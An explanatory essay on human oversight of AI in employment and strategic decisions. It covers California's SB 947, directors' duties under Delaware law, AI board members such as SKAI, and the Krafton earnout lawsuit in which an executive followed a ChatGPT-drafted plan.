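Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) quotes his objections. He agreed that unregulated software could harm workers, but thought the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even harmless tools. He also opposed its limits on customer ratings, which he considered useful for identifying and rewarding good employees.

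His other reason was that California's privacy agency had just written its own rules on automated decisions. BSA (2026), a software trade group, quotes him as wanting to "assess the efficacy of these regulations" before adding a statute.

The 2025 bill would have covered almost all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and the assignment of work. According to the National Law Review, it would also have protected independent contractors and required employers to give notice before using most such software. The new law drops all of this, along with the bill's limits on the use of customer ratings.

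Legislators weakened SB 947 again in the summer of 2026:

| | Draft of June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| The reviewer's task | Carry out an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision, if need be with the same data |
| What workers can see | A copy of up to 12 months of their data | A description of their data |
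| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned only for punishing workers who exercise their legal rights |

Dropping contractors from SB 947 matters most for drivers and couriers. A self-employed courier whose app locks him out has no rights under the bill, although the European directive protects workers like him. Uber and Lyft opposed the June draft.

Job applicants in California will have to rely on the privacy agency's regulations, which apply from 1 January 2027 to businesses that use software to make hiring decisions without human involvement. BSA explains that a person counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A manager who glances at red applicants for five seconds would fail this test, as she does in the UK. Her employer would therefore have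 to notify applicants beforehand and, in general, let them opt out or appeal to a person.

### Unions and business groups

The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947. In a joint letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the federation and its allies argued that software now manages workers with unprecedented speed and secrecy. They cited Amazon warehouses where, they said, automated speed quotas made workers skip bathroom breaks. They also cited a 2025 survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those (about 12% of all the managers) let it decide without human input.

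The quotas are a poor argument for the law as signed, because a human reviewer could confirm that a worker missed his quota without asking whether it was reasonable. The survey is more relevant, though it doesn't show how many of those managers let AI dismiss people rather than set their pay.

The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups replied that the June draft covered low-risk software and businesses of every size. They expected it to raise costs, expose small employers to lawsuits over any misstep and discourage the development of tools that could reduce bias. Some of these objections applied less after the legislature narrowed the bill. Employers that rarely dismiss people because of a score will also have little extra work.

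After the summer's amendments, BSA complained more specifically that SB 947 covers some decisions the privacy agency had left out of its own rules. The agency had considered regulating software whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision, but chose to cover only decisions without human involvement. One dismissal could therefore fall under several sets of rules with different tests, which an employer could reasonably find confusing. But the agency's test leaves workers unprotected when a manager meets the formal conditions and still gives the software too much weight. SB 947 at least requires the manager to find support for the result.

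### The manager who looks at the score first

BSA also objected that SB 947 doesn't define when an employer "primarily relies" on software. Suppose a warehouse manager sees that a worker has a productivity score of 31 out of 100 and that the software recommends dismissal. She then reads his file, talks to his supervisor and dismisses him.

The order of events doesn't show whether she relied primarily on the score. If the file contains three written warnings for threatening colleagues, she would probably have dismissed him without the score, so the warnings look like the main reason. If the file contains only good evaluations and she dismisses him anyway, the score was almost certainly the main reason.

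The case is difficult when the employee's file shows average evaluations and a few late arrivals. The manager may sincerely believe she dismissed him for lateness, but she read the file after the software had recommended dismissal, and anchoring could have made a minor fault look serious. She also might never have opened the file without the score. A court could ask which evidence carried the most weight, whether she would have dismissed him without the score, or whether the score started the process. The first two questions seem closer to the ordinary meaning of "primarily", but the statute doesn't rule out the third.

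The employer has to prove that the score was secondary, which will be hard if the manager kept no record of her reasons. The cautious course is to follow the rules for primary reliance whenever a score has led to a dismissal. The manager has already done much of the corroboration by reading the file and speaking to the supervisor.

Employers may still resist, because the notice would tell the worker in writing that software was the main basis for his dismissal, which could encourage him to complain. An employer that wants to avoid sending the notice could ask a second manager to judge the case from the file and the supervisor's account, without seeing the score or the recommendation. If she would also dismiss him, the employer has some evidence that the decision didn't depend on the software. Otherwise, the employer has a good reason to reconsider before he loses his job.

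## Investment, acquisitions and company strategy

Strategic decisions, such as buying a business, building a factory or leaving a country, are rare, large and hard-to-reverse choices about what an organisation will do or own. An employer that dismisses ten people a year can compare the cases and may notice if its software keeps making the same mistake, but it might buy another business only once in ten years and so have little to compare the purchase with.

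The results of strategic decisions are also slow to appear. A company that buys a supplier may wait five years to find out whether it paid too much, and even then it can't easily separate the effect of the purchase from that of the economy. People often disagree about the aim, too, and checking the figures won't settle that. One director may want the supplier for its profits, while another wants to keep it away from a competitor.

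All these features vary in degree. A chain that buys 50 dental practices a year at similar prices soon learns which kinds do well, so each purchase is fairly routine. Buying a second practice is a strategic decision for a dentist who has only one.

### Why a trade is usually not a strategic decision

Trading programs buy and sell shares worth billions without anyone approving each order. Despite the sums involved, these are not strategic decisions. A program may place thousands of similar orders a day, and the firm can see almost at once whether they make money. It can usually sell tomorrow what it bought today, and nobody disputes that the aim is profit at an acceptable risk. People set the limits on what the program may buy or lose, which puts them over the loop.

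Those limits can be a strategic matter even though the trades are not, because a firm seldom has to decide how much a program may lose before it must stop, and a wrong decision can ruin the firm. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market. Each order was small, but together they lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes and nearly destroyed it.

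### Four ways to delegate one acquisition

Suppose a bicycle maker with a board of seven is thinking of buying a company that makes brakes, for about $40 million. It could delegate part of the decision to software in four ways:

| Degree of delegation | What the software does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering facts | Reads the brake maker's 3,000 contracts and lists those that end if the owner changes | What the brake maker is worth, and whether to buy it |
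| Recommending | Values the company and advises the board to buy it | Whether to follow the advice |
| Choosing within limits | Bids in the auction, up to $42 million | Whether to bid, and the limit |
| Voting | Casts one of the board's seven votes | The other six votes |

Even an AI system that only gathers facts can affect a company's decision. If its list of facts about a brake maker leaves out the contract with the brake maker's largest customer, a director may not notice.

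Software may have less power when it votes than when it bids. The bidding program can commit $42 million by itself, while the voting program decides the outcome only if the six people split three against three. If each of them were equally likely to vote either way, that would happen 31% of the time, but the real figure is probably far lower because directors usually agree before they vote. Software would have much more influence if all seven human directors habitually followed its recommendations than if it held a seat on the board.

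### What directors may rely on

Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, does not allow software to serve as a company director. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a company under the direction of its board and requires every director to be "a natural person". A human director could still vote exactly as software advises.

The law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on information from its officers and employees, according to a summary by Independent Sector (2016), an American association of charities. It also protects directors who rely on outsiders, if the company chose them with reasonable care and the director reasonably believes the matter is within their expertise. This protection clearly covers reliance on a valuation from an investment bank but may not cover reliance on one from a chatbot.

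A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that AI is not a "person" under this rule, so directors must rely on the people who use the AI and validate its output. On this view, the bicycle maker's directors would be protected if their finance director had tested the valuation software and vouched for its figure. A director who asked a chatbot for a valuation the night before the meeting would have nobody to rely on. A record normally describes what has happened rather than what a model expects, which weakens the argument that a forecast from the company's own system is one of its records.

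Under the business judgment rule, which Delaware's guide *The Delaware Way* explains, courts rarely second-guess directors who acted loyally and carefully, even if their decision turns out badly. Acting carefully includes finding out the relevant facts. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without reading the agreement. Directors who bought the brake maker because a dashboard showed a green light would risk the same finding. They might not have to pay damages, though, because Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

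Some commentators have described what care might require of directors who use AI. An article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) concludes that directors who use AI to monitor a company don't need to understand the model's inner workings, but must make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise it. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds specifics, including regular reports to the board and periodic reviews of the system's performance. Such reviews suit software that flags suspicious payments every day, but a board can learn much less from reviewing software that has advised on only two acquisitions.

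Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts should defer to directors only where AI informs human judgement and does not replace it. Otherwise, they warn, the business judgment rule could protect "abdication". The principle is attractive but hard to apply, because minutes may look the same whether directors weighed an AI recommendation or merely accepted it. A board could produce better evidence of its own judgement by having each director write down a view of a proposed acquisition before anyone sees the recommendation.

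### Who answers for an AI-assisted investment

Financial regulators have mostly continued to hold firms' managers responsible when firms use AI. The EU's markets regulator said in 2024 that a firm's management is responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In September 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on existing rules, including a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for particular parts of a firm. In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines under which boards and senior managers would oversee AI risks.

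In December 2025, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, listed AI agents that act without human validation as a risk and suggested that firms consider where they need a human in the loop. Neither statement requires a person to approve every investment.

They also leave a manager unsure how much supervision is enough. In January 2026 a committee of the British Parliament asked the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, how much assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. If an AI system picks shares for a fund and the fund loses 30% of its value, the manager needs to know whether regulators will see the loss as the result of a risk she was entitled to take or as a failure to supervise the system. Regulators can't tell which it was from the size of the loss, because even a careful manager can lose 30% in a bad year.

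### An AI director and an AI observer

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has given an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) introduces SKAI as an independent board member and says it analyses the fund's documents, including board decisions since 2008. SKAI votes on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to Marabai's *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025).

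According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of the fund's annual report for 2025, SKAI joined the board on 26 September and took part in six of its seven meetings in the rest of the year. The board decides by simple majority. Until 20 December it had six human members, so SKAI could have broken any tie among them. The attendance figures don't show whether this ever happened. According to the same report, the board uses AI to process information and prepare recommendations, so SKAI may have a formal vote but work mainly as an adviser.

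The vote may also be unlawful. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakh company law, like Delaware's, allows only natural persons to be directors. The fund replied that a special law lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov, whose law firm advises investors, objects that the shareholder's power to elect directors doesn't determine who is eligible.

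He also sees a practical problem with written votes. SKAI can't sign a ballot, so somebody presumably has to sign on its behalf, but Kazakh directors may not delegate their duties. The fund held 16 of its 21 board meetings in 2025 by written vote. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation if a court overturns a decision SKAI took part in. The risk may be small, since under the rules he describes, only the shareholder (the government, which appointed SKAI) or a director who was absent or voted against a board decision can challenge it.

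Fergana News, a Central Asian news site, asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt. The fund could answer by publishing the cases where SKAI disagreed with the human directors and what happened afterwards.

In February 2024, International Holding Company (IHC, 2024), an investment company in Abu Dhabi, announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) nevertheless calls Aiden Insight a board member and compares it with Vital, the system that a Hong Kong firm named as the sixth member of its board ten years earlier.

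Aiden Insight has no vote, but it may have more influence than SKAI, which does. In a later press release on Zawya, IHC's chief executive says that Aiden Insight's recommendations "have been adopted and implemented" by senior executives. The company does not say how many recommendations the executives rejected or whether those they followed made money. IHC has more than 1,200 subsidiaries, so it could test a recommendation about costs, for example, by applying it to a random half of a group of similar subsidiaries and comparing the two halves' results.

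Other investors describe a smaller role for AI. The Swedish firm EQT uses a system called Motherbrain to search for promising start-ups, and EQT's staff decide which to invest in. The successful companies that a firm says its system found are not enough to judge the system by, because it may also have suggested many poor companies and missed many good ones.

### The chatbot and the $250 million payment

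A Delaware court case documents in unusual detail how an executive used AI for a strategic decision. In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million and promised up to $250 million more in an "earnout", a payment that depends on later sales. The contract left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for specified kinds of misconduct.

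The opinion by Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, sets out the formula. If R is the studio's revenue during the earnout period, in millions of dollars, and R is above 69.8, Krafton owed

3.12 × (R − 69.8)

up to a maximum of 250. The payment therefore reached its maximum at revenue of about $150 million, and below that level each extra dollar of revenue cost Krafton more than three dollars. In May 2025 its finance staff predicted that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would lead to a payment of about $192 million. Krafton now had a strong short-term reason to want its own studio's game to come out late.

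Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase and worried that the payment would make him look like a "pushover". On 2 June a colleague, Maria Park, warned him that firing the studio's leaders for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and could bring a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel.

At ChatGPT's suggestion, he also set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked what to do if the talks failed, the chatbot produced a plan that included locking down the studio's publishing rights and presenting the dispute to fans as a matter of quality. Will found that Krafton followed most of the plan. The company shut the studio out of its Steam account, posted its own message on the studio's websites and fired the three leaders on 1 July.

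In March 2026 Will ruled that the firings and the seizure of control had broken the contract. She reinstated Gill and, as PC Gamer's *In a wild turn for the Subnautica 2 lawsuit* reports, extended the earnout period by 258 days. The two sides settled that summer before she decided whether Krafton owed any money. *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*, by the games journalist Matthew Wilson, reports that Gill stepped down again and that the game's developers were promised larger bonuses. Krafton did not disclose the terms, as 문 (2026) notes in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*.

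A person made every decision in this case, so a human-in-the-loop requirement would have changed nothing. Automation bias doesn't explain Kim's conduct well, because he rejected the right answer when both Park and the chatbot gave it to him, and followed the chatbot only once its answers helped him do what he already wanted. A colleague who thought the plan unwise might have delayed or refused to write it, whereas ChatGPT wrote it on request. But the opinion can't show that Kim would have behaved differently without the chatbot, since he had a motive, a legal department and colleagues willing to help.

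Krafton lost because it had no valid cause for the firings. Asking a chatbot for advice was not itself a breach of contract, but the chats helped to reveal the company's real reasons, and Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the chats. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that a court can order a company to hand over an executive's conversations with AI, which may not be confidential in the way a lawyer's advice is.

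This could be a reason for companies to keep such conversations with a deal's other records. The prompts show what the executive wanted, which a polished recommendation can hide. If Krafton's board had read Kim's questions in June, it could have given the decision to someone whose reputation didn't depend on the original price.

### Forecasts and business plans

AI may also mislead executives who have no such motive. In an experiment that José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, more than 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with each other, while the rest consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their forecast. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their predictions were worse than those of the people who had talked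 to colleagues.

This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because they all predicted the price of the same share. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the optimists would have looked skilful. The rise in confidence is more worrying than the errors, since a confident executive is less likely to look for contrary evidence. A share price forecast is also easier to judge than a strategy, because the outcome is known within a month and nobody disputes what counts as right.

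In a 2025 article in the *Strategic Management Journal*, Anil Doshi and colleagues had language models rank business plans and compared the results with human experts' rankings. One study used 60 AI-written plans and another used 60 from a competition. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but when the researchers combined evaluations from several models and differently worded prompts, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

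A director who asks one chatbot once whether to buy the brake maker is therefore using AI in the least reliable way. Asking several models in several ways takes little effort and averages out some of the random variation, though not the mistakes that the models share. The study also measured agreement with experts rather than success, and nobody knows which of the 120 plans would have made money. If experts tend to favour the wrong plans, software that agrees with them will rate those plans highly too.

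### The poor record of human deals

The argument for delegating more to AI starts with people's poor record. Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz calculated in 2005 that shareholders of American companies making acquisitions lost $240 billion between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent, based on share price changes when the deals were announced. Executives also have personal reasons to make deals or to defend old ones, as Kim did. Software has no reputation to protect, so it might recommend walking away from a deal that a chief executive is unwilling to give up.

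In the same study, a small number of very large deals caused the losses, and without them the buyers' shareholders would have gained. An AI system could therefore judge hundreds of ordinary acquisitions well and still do great harm by approving one of these deals. A board that blocked only the worst few would have prevented most of the damage.

It is also very hard to show that a system chooses better than people do. Suppose people's acquisitions succeed 40% of the time and the software's succeed 50% of the time. A researcher would need about 390 deals of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. A company that made two acquisitions a year would take 390 years to complete the test.

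Old deals are a poor substitute for new ones when testing how well a language model evaluates acquisitions. A model asked about a merger from 2000 was probably trained on text describing how it turned out, so it may be recalling the result instead of predicting it. Removing the names doesn't help much if other details identify the deal. Records also cover only completed purchases, so they can't show whether the companies that buyers turned down would have been better choices.

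This lack of evidence doesn't prove that people are better. A chief executive who has made five acquisitions has no more of a statistical record than the software, and even if three succeeded, that may be luck. The main reasons to keep the decision with directors are that it involves choosing between aims as well as predicting results, and that someone should answer to the shareholders and workers who bear the loss. Variety in how companies decide also gives some safety, because if every bicycle maker used the same software, they might all overpay for brake makers in the same year.

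A company can still gather evidence faster by testing several predictions in each deal. Before buying the brake maker, the directors could record their own forecasts and the software's for how many of its 20 largest customers will stay for a year, what it will cost to combine the two companies' computer systems, and which managers will leave. Within a year or so they would know which forecasts were more accurate. If the software's were good, the board would have a reason to trust its figures on customers and costs in the next acquisition, though not proof that it can choose which company to buy.
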